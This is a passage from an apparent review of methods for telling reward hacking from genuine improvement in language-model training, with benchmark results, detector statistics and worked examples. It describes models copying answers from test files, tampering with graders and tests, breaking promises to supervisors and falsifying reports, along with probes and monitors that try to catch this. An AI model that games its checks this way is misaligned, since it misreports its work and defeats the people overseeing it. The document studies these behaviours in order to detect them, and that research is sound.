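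Most of the evidence comes from the simulator, which represents each problem by a single number. Random rewards never changed accuracy in the simulator by more than 0.3 points, so it doesn't reproduce the 21.4-point gain. Gao concludes that elicitation dominates in models like Qwen-Math from simulating a prior strength of 0.80, not from reanalysing the published runs. The simulated results are also not entirely consistent, since elicitation was negative at prior strengths of 0.20 and 0.35 but +0.006 in a separate run at 0.25.

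Gao also checked the idea on a real model without training it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote six answers to each of 24 school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 35.4% of the time, the majority answer 45.8%, and at least one of the six 70.8%. If these rates stand in for the random, majority-vote and correct conditions, reward design accounts for 71% of the gap between random and correct. The rest, attributed to elicitation, is a difference of two and a half problems out of 24.

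A revised version of the paper adds short GRPO runs on two small models, tested on 50 problems. Elicitation was +0.04 for a Qwen model (two problems gained) and −0.02 for a Llama model (one lost). Gao labels Qwen as having the stronger prior, but Llama started with higher accuracy (0.50 against 0.44). These runs are too small to confirm the change of sign.

### Leaky and hardened tests

Developers usually decide whether to replace a weak check with a better one, and rarely choose between a correct reward and a random one. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared a weak and a hardened reward on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The weak reward used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The hardened reward used about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead.

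Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps with each reward, using the same five seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success in advance. The criterion was that training with the leaky tests should lower the score on 292 held-out tasks by less than 1.5 points, as measured by the more extensive tests.

The model trained on the hardened tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74, so the result met the criterion. Both trained models did better than the original model. The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but this inflation came with no detectable loss on the held-out tasks. Any quirks in the extra tests should favour the model trained on tests of that kind, which makes the small gap more convincing.

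The leaky tests still rewarded many bad programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The other failures came from faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The 95% interval for the share of wrong programs is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster in a few tasks. This part of the study was exploratory, and the share fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang refined the rules for excluding the other kinds of failure.

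The average share of false positives (wrong programs that pass) hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, even though rewarding them could have made them more common. When a group's passing programs include both correct ones and false positives, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either kind. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were false positives, and training pushed the model towards them.

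The untrained model already made the same mistakes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and recorded how often the original tests accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. Tasks where this happened more often also produced more false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). Zhang found no signs of deliberate exploits and concludes that the leaky tests selected existing errors without teaching the model to seek them out.

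Two other small models also had large shares of genuinely wrong programs (45.37% and 62.78%). When Zhang trained new copies of both for 800 steps, false positives did not become more common, although the test could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. Larger models or longer training might give a different result. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, where the model had already seen the exploit and every prompt offered it, correctness collapsed within 20 rounds.

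### Equal rewards, unequal behaviour

A coin-flip reward differs from a correct one both in the information it carries and in how much it changes the model. As a model improves, a correct reward is given to more of its answers, while a coin flip still rewards about half of them. GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If a model is right 95% of the time, independently on each answer, a correct reward produces no update in about 66% of groups of eight, compared with less than 1% for coin flips. The model trained on coin flips therefore keeps changing after the other has almost stopped.

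A yoked control removes this difference by giving the second learner exactly the rewards that the first earned, in the same order, whatever the second does. The design comes from experiments on animals. In 1967, Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the other dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided.

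*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) did the same with identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. The first copy had a 90% chance of a reward for choosing B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. A yoked copy received the same rewards as the first, regardless of its own choices. Both copies also received a small penalty for choosing B first.

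Over 4,096 games in eight pairs, the first copies chose B and then A 4,039 times. Their yoked twins did so only 634 times, and mostly learned to avoid the cost by choosing A first. The two groups had earned identical rewards, so no one could have told from the rewards alone which copies had learned the rule.

Schulz then trained all the copies on a new version of the game. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards improved faster, by an average of 4.02 points. But the two copies in each pair had also practised different answers. When Schulz trained further copies to imitate the answers of the copies that had controlled their rewards, without giving them those rewards, they gained most of the same advantage. Yoking alone therefore doesn't show whether the rewards or the practice made the difference.

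A second experiment fixed the answers in advance, so both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards in each update. For one copy, the rewards always followed B and then A, and for the other they fell at random. The first copy again learned a new task faster, by 8.67 points, in all 16 pairs. This design isolates the link between answers and rewards much better, though only for small models and simple games. It also measured the speed of later learning, not how well the copies did on the task that first earned the rewards.

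### Why the cause of a gain does not settle whether it is hacking

With enough runs, all these controls can show how far a gain depends on the reward, but a gain from hacking depends on the reward too. When the coding model learned to copy expected answers, the number of its programs that passed the tests rose from 50 to 95 out of 100, while the number that were fully correct fell from 45 to 38. Suppose a copy trained on random rewards stays at 50 and 45. The true-minus-random gap is then −7 points on correctness and 45 points on the tests, all 45 of them due to using the tests as the reward. A yoked control could give the same result, because breaking the link between behaviour and reward stops a model from learning an exploit as well as from learning to program.

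A gain that also appears under random rewards may still come from an exploit. Random rewards have no flaw to exploit, but they can make a model's existing behaviors more common, as they did with Qwen's use of code. Those behaviors may include an exploit that the starting model already used some of the time. A policy trained on random rewards therefore needs the same checks as any other benign control.

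These experiments also measure the average effect of a training method over several runs, while an evaluator often has to judge one policy. The eight random-reward runs from OLMo's mid-training checkpoint used the same method but produced very different models, so an evaluator would have to test any one of them directly to judge it. Zhang could rule out hacking in the strict sense for the average model trained on leaky tests only because it had improved on the held-out tasks, even though many of the programs that earned its rewards were wrong.

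## What happens when the loophole is closed or the grader's preference is reversed?

A policy can also serve as its own control. The evaluator keeps the trained model fixed, changes one feature of the task or the grader, and measures the change in score. A gain that depends on a loophole should disappear when the evaluator closes it, while a gain from real skill should remain. Both measurements come from the same policy, so the evaluator doesn't need to find a harmless policy at the same distance.

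Suppose the coding model passes the tests on 95 of 100 tasks, partly by copying expected answers from the test file. The evaluator moves the tests to a separate machine, and the model now passes only 60. The loophole may not explain all 35 lost points, because the model can no longer run the tests while it works, and that would slow an honest programmer too. A harmless change of the same size helps to separate the two effects. If the evaluator stops the model from running the tests but leaves the file readable, and the model passes 85, then

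loophole effect = score after harmless change − score after closing the loophole = 85 − 60 = 25.

The other 10 points reflect the extra difficulty, and may understate it because a model that copies answers has little need to run tests. The evaluator can check this by moving the tests for a benign policy of similar skill and measuring how much its score falls.

Closing a loophole shows what a model can do without it, but a model that cheated earlier may also have been able to do the work honestly, or it may find another loophole. A score that stays high after the change is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't cheat in earlier runs.

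### Hardened environments

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, processing data and speeding up programs. Every task has an honest solution, but an agent can also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required check, taking answers from a file the task does not mention, or altering the code that measures its result. The benchmark identifies exploits from the record of the agent's actions and grades correctness separately on hidden data, so a run can be both correct and exploitative.

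Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training as R1-Zero but was post-trained mainly with supervised training. Because the two models' entire post-training differs, reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gap.

The smallest rates deserve little weight because they can't be simple shares of runs. Each model attempted ten instances of six steps in each family of tasks, plus 35 chains of tasks in total, so a single exploit would be at least 1% of a model's results in one family. Yet the paper reports family rates as low as 0.3%.

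Thaman then hardened the environment by randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the grading code and restricting access to files.

| Environment | Correct runs | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 6.5% |
| Hardened | 82.8% | 0.8% |

The success rate barely changed, which suggests that hardening did not make the honest work much harder and that the agents rarely needed the exploits to succeed. If every prevented exploit had been the only way to get a correct answer, the success rate would have fallen by nearly six points. In one example, o3 copied precomputed answers from a file it was not meant to use. When the hardened environment removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly, so its score did not drop.

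The fall in exploits is better evidence about the environment than about the agents, because an agent can't copy from a missing file even if it would. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The 13 published model rates average 4.6%, not 6.5%, so the hardening comparison may cover a different mix of runs.

Thaman's harder tasks show why evaluators need a separate control for difficulty. The exploits were still available, but honest work rose from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If hardening an environment also made honest work harder, it would remove some exploits but make models more likely to use the rest, and the evaluator would see only the net change.

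### Tests that no honest program can pass

An evaluator can also make a high score impossible to earn honestly. ImpossibleBench (2025), a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a list in ascending order while the test checks for descending order. A program that follows the specification fails, so a pass implies that the model departed from it. The evaluator can therefore recognise cheating without a judge or hidden tests.

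Passing is clear evidence of cheating only if the model was instructed that the specification takes priority over the tests. Without that instruction, a programmer who finds that the two disagree might reasonably conclude that the specification is out of date. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified created a similar conflict by accident, and a model could pass them by reproducing the original fix from memory.

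Thaman points out that ImpossibleBench tests whether a model will fabricate a solution when no honest one exists, while the Reward Hacking Benchmark tests whether it takes a shortcut when it could do the work properly. A model that cheats only as a last resort would do badly on the first and well on the second.

### Changing the form of an answer

When a language model grades written answers, there may be no file to lock. The loophole may be the judge's taste, such as a preference for bullet points. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for gains that depend on such preferences by rewriting each answer in two ways. One changes the form and keeps the content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The other is meant to change the content and keep the form. If J(y) is the judge's score for answer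 y, the two sensitivities are

Δ_form = J(y) − average score after changing the form,
Δ_content = J(y) − average score after changing the content.

Each average covers five rewritten versions. The test statistic is

G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mainly on form, and the method flags the answer.

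In one example, a clear summary scored 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its score fell by 0.08 when the form changed and by 0.15 when the content changed, so G is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35. A repetitive answer full of headings scored 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Changing its form lowered the score by 0.31, while changing its content raised it by 0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6.

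Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but it falls outside that range whenever one sensitivity is positive and the other negative. This can hide an exploit. For example, if changing an answer's form lowered its score by 0.10 and changing its content raised it by 0.20, G would be −1, and the method would not flag the answer even though its score depended on its form.

A rewrite can also damage the answer, which then deserves a lower score. The researchers therefore check automatically that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. In a sample of 100 rewrites of each type, people agreed that the meaning was the same in 87%. When a change of form failed the automatic checks, the false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

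The same checks cause a problem for the content changes, which are mostly paraphrases or extracts. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning leaves the quality of the content unchanged, so a judge that scored only meaning would give it the same score. Δ_content would then be close to zero even for an excellent answer, and a slight layout preference could push G close to 1.

On 1,200 answers labelled by people, Akter and colleagues report an overall precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%. These figures match the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, while the average across all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall. Besides the stress test, the full detector tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human scores and checks whether the reasoning is valid. Removing the stress test lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so most of its performance comes from the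 other parts.

For reinforcement learning in games and simulations, the stress test alters features of the environment, such as its physics. A simulated robot that exploits a bug should then lose its reward, but a robot with a legitimate, finely tuned gait might lose it too. The paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labelled episodes. These figures are poor evidence for the stress test, because they had already appeared in an earlier paper for the same number of episodes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) credited them to six detectors, none of which alters the environment and compares scores.

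### Planting a bias in the judge

If the researchers put the loophole there themselves, they know exactly what the score would have been without it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with language model judges that score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B on the reward

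J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if an answer contains a planted feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, good wishes to the reader, and praise of the answer itself. Each run used one feature, with tasks in either instruction following or health care.

Both scores apply to the same answers, so closing the loophole does not change the task or its difficulty. In six of the eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model did not find these features in time because good wishes are too rare in instruction following and the chosen layout is too rare in health answers.

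They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature both pass set thresholds. Since b is either 0 or 1, the average gap is half the share of all answers with the feature. Both quantities therefore track how widely the exploit has spread, and both can pass their thresholds without the clean score falling.

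Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Wang and colleagues measure this association with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.02 for good wishes in health answers, where hacking began at step 68, and 0.53 for self-praise in instruction following, where it began at step 478. The pattern is based on six runs, but one possible explanation is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that happen to contain it.

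For each dataset, Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the clean judge alone, and they tested all the models on a benchmark from the same field.

| Training reward | Instruction following | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bias towards certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bias towards a layout | 27.3 | no hacking |
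| Bias towards good wishes | no hacking | 43.2 |

Two of the biased health models did slightly better than the original model, so they would look like modest successes without the clean run for comparison. They fell 3.0 and 4.2 points short of the clean run, which shows the improvement that training could have produced. The clean judge is still a language model with its own biases, so it serves only as a reference for quality.

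Because Wang and colleagues planted the biases, they also knew when hacking began in each run and could test a detector against those onsets. The detector is a language model agent that reads the training logs without seeing the clean scores or the bonuses. The best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The main comparison includes only runs that hacked. Runs on the clean judge would be good controls because their outputs also change over hundreds of steps, and they would show how often the agent reports hacking where there is none.

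### Reversing what the model believes

All these tests change the task, the answer or the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what a model believes its grader rewards. The work comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be the scoring process in training, an evaluation or a monitor during deployment.

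Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers does not work reliably, because the model may doubt the claim or recognise that it is being tested. In some transcripts, a model followed the user's preference over the grader's stated one because it expected the real graders to reward that choice.

The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented articles, memos and other documents that present a claim as fact. The documents describe what an authority prefers but never show a model acting on the preference, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

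In Contrastive SDF, two copies of the same model train on documents that describe opposite preferences. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact Python syntax for building lists), while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users, with the amount of text closely matched. Both copies then write code for the same tasks.

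Let G be the grader, D the opposing authority, f a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its alternative. The grader gap is

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A negative gap means that the model follows the other authority's preference instead.

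### Why one copy is not enough

The researchers first tried documents that described only one authority, testing them on models they had trained to please a known authority. The behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used them. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Describing a second authority with the opposite preference blocks this inference.

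Even with two opposed authorities, the result from only one copy of the model would be ambiguous. That copy may use comprehensions 90% of the time because it already preferred them, or because the documents keep mentioning them. The second copy started with the same habits and reads as much about comprehensions, so these influences largely cancel when one copy's rate is subtracted from the other's.

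A simple model makes the cancellation explicit. Let b be the log odds that a copy uses comprehensions without regard to anyone's preference. Let g and d be the pull of the grader's and the other authority's preferences, and k how well the copy has absorbed the documents. The log odds are b + k(g − d) for the first copy and b − k(g − d) for the second. Their difference is

2k(g − d),

and b has dropped out. The gap therefore measures the grader's influence relative to the other authority's. A gap of zero may mean that the model follows both equally or ignores both.

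Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log odds, log[R/(1 − R)], where R is the rate of the feature. A plain difference in rates can hide a strong effect when a feature is already very common or very rare.

### The trend over one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run on o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, included as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. The features were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. With six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

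Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities trended upwards in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoints. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for all three. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but mixed on two other evaluations.

The three pairings without the grader, those among users, leadership and the law, are the controls. Their gaps changed comparatively little, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, describes them as near zero. This is evidence against a general increase in how strongly the model takes sides between authorities.

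The controls leave two other explanations open. The first is that later checkpoints absorb documents better, which would raise k and increase every gap in proportion. A gap near zero would stay near zero, but any existing gap in the grader's favour would widen. The researchers examined this possibility and several others separately and concluded that none adequately explains the rise. The second is that the other authorities all lost influence together. But if the fictional law never had much influence, a growing gap between it and the grader must come mainly from the grader.

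The probability of 1.000 accounts for chance variation in the evaluation answers, but not for differences between training runs. Each rate comes from one trained copy, and there was only one o3 run. When the researchers retrained a copy five times in one setting, its final rates stayed between 82% and 86%, although the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

A second experiment tested a more important choice than quotation marks. To finish a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The last column below shows the published rates as log odds.

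| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Gap (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy in the first column. Learning that the grader wanted honesty removed most of this behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. Someone who trained only the first copy would have seen this drop and might have concluded that the grader's preference had no effect. The gap between the two copies was also larger at the late checkpoint on a task where the model could falsify a report.

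These checkpoints differ from the publicly released o3. A reader's comment on the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that safety training would make the model give more weight to the leadership's wishes. The reader adds that a strict company policy on quotation marks is odd, which could make the model less inclined to follow the leadership over the grader.

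### Models trained to hack

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

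Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided an independent check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems, an exploit the SDF documents never mention. The table shows the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Opposing authority | Original model | Reward hacker |
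|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |

The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply. It could also be because the documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less influence on a model from another company. On the promise-breaking task, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error.

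The comparison lacks a control for the training itself. Each hacker has learned an exploit, but it has also gone through more reinforcement learning than its original model. The grader gap also grew over the o3 run, which was not designed to teach hacking. A better control would train gpt-oss-120b on the same problems for the same number of steps, with tests it could not alter. If its gap also rose to about 86 points, the method would be detecting reinforcement learning rather than hacking.

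### Seeking reward without hacking it

Reward-seeking refers to a model's motive and reward hacking to its effect on the score, so either can occur without the other.

| | Exploits a flaw in the score | Does the intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on beliefs about the grader | Works out what the grader fails to check, and neglects it | Tries to please an accurate grader, and so does the task well |
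| Does not consider the grader | Skips difficult tests out of a learned habit | Does what the user asked for |

The boat that circles to collect bonus items is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model whose only goal is a favourable verdict from its grader may behave perfectly as long as the grader is accurate. Its behaviour becomes a problem when the grader is flawed or absent, or when the model predicts that it is.

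The grader gap could therefore miss a hacking model that has one narrow, habitual exploit, and it could wrongly flag a well-behaved model that pays close attention to its grader. Written reasoning does not reliably show whether a model is hacking either. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, 72% of the exploits in runs with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, and Thaman found that agents often presented the exploit as ordinary efficiency. Some of these agents also reasoned about what the checker would accept.

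The gap does not show whether a model follows its grader because it values approval for its own sake or because it wants to avoid modification and protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post from the project, acknowledges that the results fit both explanations. It proposes changing a different belief, about whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goal. A model that seeks approval only to protect that goal should stop seeking it from a grader it believes lacks that power.

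Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could track the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader has begun to reward something they did not intend. The researchers have not yet tested the gap as a warning sign. Testing it would require training runs with both sound and flawed graders, to see how often the gap rises when there is no loophole.

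## How far can the verdict of such a test be trusted?

A diagnostic can pass or fail a test by chance, whatever it measures. Even one that can tell hacking from real improvement in the test may give mostly false alarms in practice, or miss hacking that arises differently from the test's examples.

### Sampling error

In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, the diagnostic that came closest to passing had a correlation of 0.44 over 20 subsets of the log, when it needed 0.50. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate margin of error for a correlation r calculated from n pairs of values:

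z = ½ log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

The value of z is 0.472, with a standard error of 0.243. Its 95% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.948, which converts back to a correlation between 0.00 and 0.74. The true correlation could be zero or well above the threshold, so the miss doesn't show whether there is a signal.

This calculation assumes 20 independent subsets with one pair of values each. The published correlations seem to combine the values from two policies, which would make 40 pairs and an interval of 0.15 to 0.66. But both policies' values come from the same logged games, so the 40 pairs are not independent either. Both intervals include 0.50.

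The threshold of 0.50 is also uncertain because it depends on a second correlation from the same subsets. The two correlations differed by 0.09, less than the required 0.15, but with 20 independent subsets the standard error of that difference is nearly 0.3.

Narrowing the margin on the first correlation to about ±0.1 would take around 250 subsets, or 25,000 games at the same subset size. Cutting the existing log into smaller pieces would not help much, because each piece would give noisier values. A longer log would still contain only the same policies. The interval describes how the result might change with another log, but not with another hacking policy or control.

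The number of policies limits what a test can show about false alarms. If an alarm stays silent on all n independent benign policies, the highest false-positive rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test raises no alarms on benign policies, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 95% with one policy and 26% with ten. An evaluator needs 59 benign policies without an alarm to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below about 5%.

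### Base rates

A detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate do not show how often its alarms are right. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are hacks. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and π the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is

sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

The classifier of Belenky and colleagues caught 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 runs.

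| Share of runs that are hacks | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 830 | 450 | 65% |
| 32% (as in the test set) | 2,683 | 338 | 89% |

Nearly nine in ten of the same detector's alarms are correct on the test set, but only one in seven is correct when 1% of runs are hacks. The detector could still be useful at that rate. Out of 10,000 runs, people would have to check only the 578 it flagged, and they would find 83 of the 100 hacks. Automatically discarding every flagged run would be harder to justify, because 495 of them would not be hacks.

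At a base rate of 1% and the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.84% for half of the alarms to be right, and to 0.09% for 90% of them to be right. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, far more than the 467 in this test set.

The false-positive rate can also change when the detector is used on new data. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a probe on general examples of deception and then applied it to programming answers. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives gave 9.6% on the programming data, and one meant to give 10% gave 39.7%. At the second threshold the probe caught 88% of hacks, so if 1% of answers were hacks, only about 2% of the answers it flagged would be hacks.

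Matched controls also matter when judging how far to trust an alarm. Suppose an alarm's false-positive rate is 5% across all benign policies but 50% among the distant ones, and 10% of distant policies are hacking. With a sensitivity of 83%, an alarm on a distant policy is right only 16% of the time. An evaluator who used the overall false-positive rate would calculate 65%.

### Choosing the best result

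When researchers keep only the most striking of several noisy results, they tend to overstate the effect. Suppose an evaluator tests ten policies that have lost nothing on the true goal, and each measured change has a standard error of 0.02. On average, the worst of the ten will appear to have lost 0.031, and an evaluator looking for a hacking policy would likely pick that one. This effect is often called the winner's curse. The Wordle policy whose apparent loss vanished when Roussel repeated the training is an example.

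The same applies to diagnostics. If six independent diagnostics are all useless and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass in 26% of studies. Smaller choices also matter. Wong and colleagues trained probes on five layers of the model and, for each task, reported the layer with the highest AUC on the test data. For biographies, that AUC was 0.918 on only 93 examples, and it is probably somewhat too high because they chose the layer using those same examples.

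Preregistration, which Zhang used for the comparison of leaky and hardened tests, limits this kind of selection, but a preregistered criterion can still be unsound. Roussel fixed the rule for the six Wordle diagnostics in advance, and two of them still had no chance of passing.

Replication tests the chosen result on new data. Selection inflated the first result, but it doesn't affect the second as long as the researchers report it whatever it shows. Averaging the two would bring back part of the bias. The replication also has to repeat every step whose outcome might vary. Running the same trained model on new tasks tests the measurement, but testing the training method requires training a new model with another seed.

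### Do manufactured hackers resemble natural ones?

Roussel made the hacking policies by imitation because reinforcement learning had not produced any. EleutherAI had similar trouble with a set of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Its researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that a weak test had missed.

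The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of exploits and tested them on types of exploit not in the examples. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35%. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. The same fine-tuning therefore produced a general tendency to hack in gpt-oss-20b but hardly any in Qwen3-32B.

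A later experiment by EleutherAI suggests that early hacks can also look different from deliberate ones. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on exploits, saved checkpoints, and tried to estimate how often each checkpoint would exploit a problem. Exploits were so rare at first that measuring them directly would have taken too many samples, so the researchers used importance sampling. They trained a second copy of the model to exploit, took the opening words of its reasoning, and had each checkpoint continue from there. They then weighted each successful exploit by the importance weight of its opening.

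| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates are up to about 100,000 times too low, and some later ones exceed 100%, which is impossible for a rate. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the actual exploits came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Early exploits mostly seemed accidental, so openings about cheating rarely led to the kind of exploit the model was producing then. A detector tested only on deliberate cheating could also miss this early stage.

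The trend in the estimates was a better predictor than their values. From the first checkpoints, it predicted with an AUC of 1.00 which types of exploit would become common. But only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from models trained on different material, so, as the researchers point out, the task was mostly to tell these models apart.

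Fine-tuning can also leave traces unrelated to the behaviour of interest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained to show a particular behaviour. The training left such strong traces in the activations that detection was probably easier than after ordinary training on varied data.

Damage from fine-tuning can make detection harder instead. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 small models trained to follow a hidden decision rule, retrained each by a gentler method, and then tried nine tools for recovering the rules. One tool, which reads words from a model's activations, improved most on the models whose general ability had improved most. They recommend checking that a manufactured model still answers ordinary questions well, that its reasoning resembles the original model's, and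 that its activations do not reveal the behaviour. These studies concern hidden behaviours in general, but the checks also apply to manufactured hackers and their controls.

Models sometimes learn to reward hack without researchers deliberately inducing it. Wong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the chance to overwrite the function that tested its programs, and the model learned to do so unprompted in all ten runs. One simple exploit worked on every problem, which may be why hacking emerged much more readily than in EleutherAI's experiments. They also trained the model on the same problems without the loophole. These runs would be good candidates for benign controls, but Wong and colleagues used them to measure performance and did not match them on distance.

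Natural hackers vary widely from run to run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%. Policies taken from the same training step in different runs can therefore be at very different stages of hacking.

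### Using the verdict in training

Developers may want to use a detector to prevent hacking as well as measure it. During training, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged answer, or exclude flagged answers so that the model does not learn from them. A detector used this way is called a monitor.

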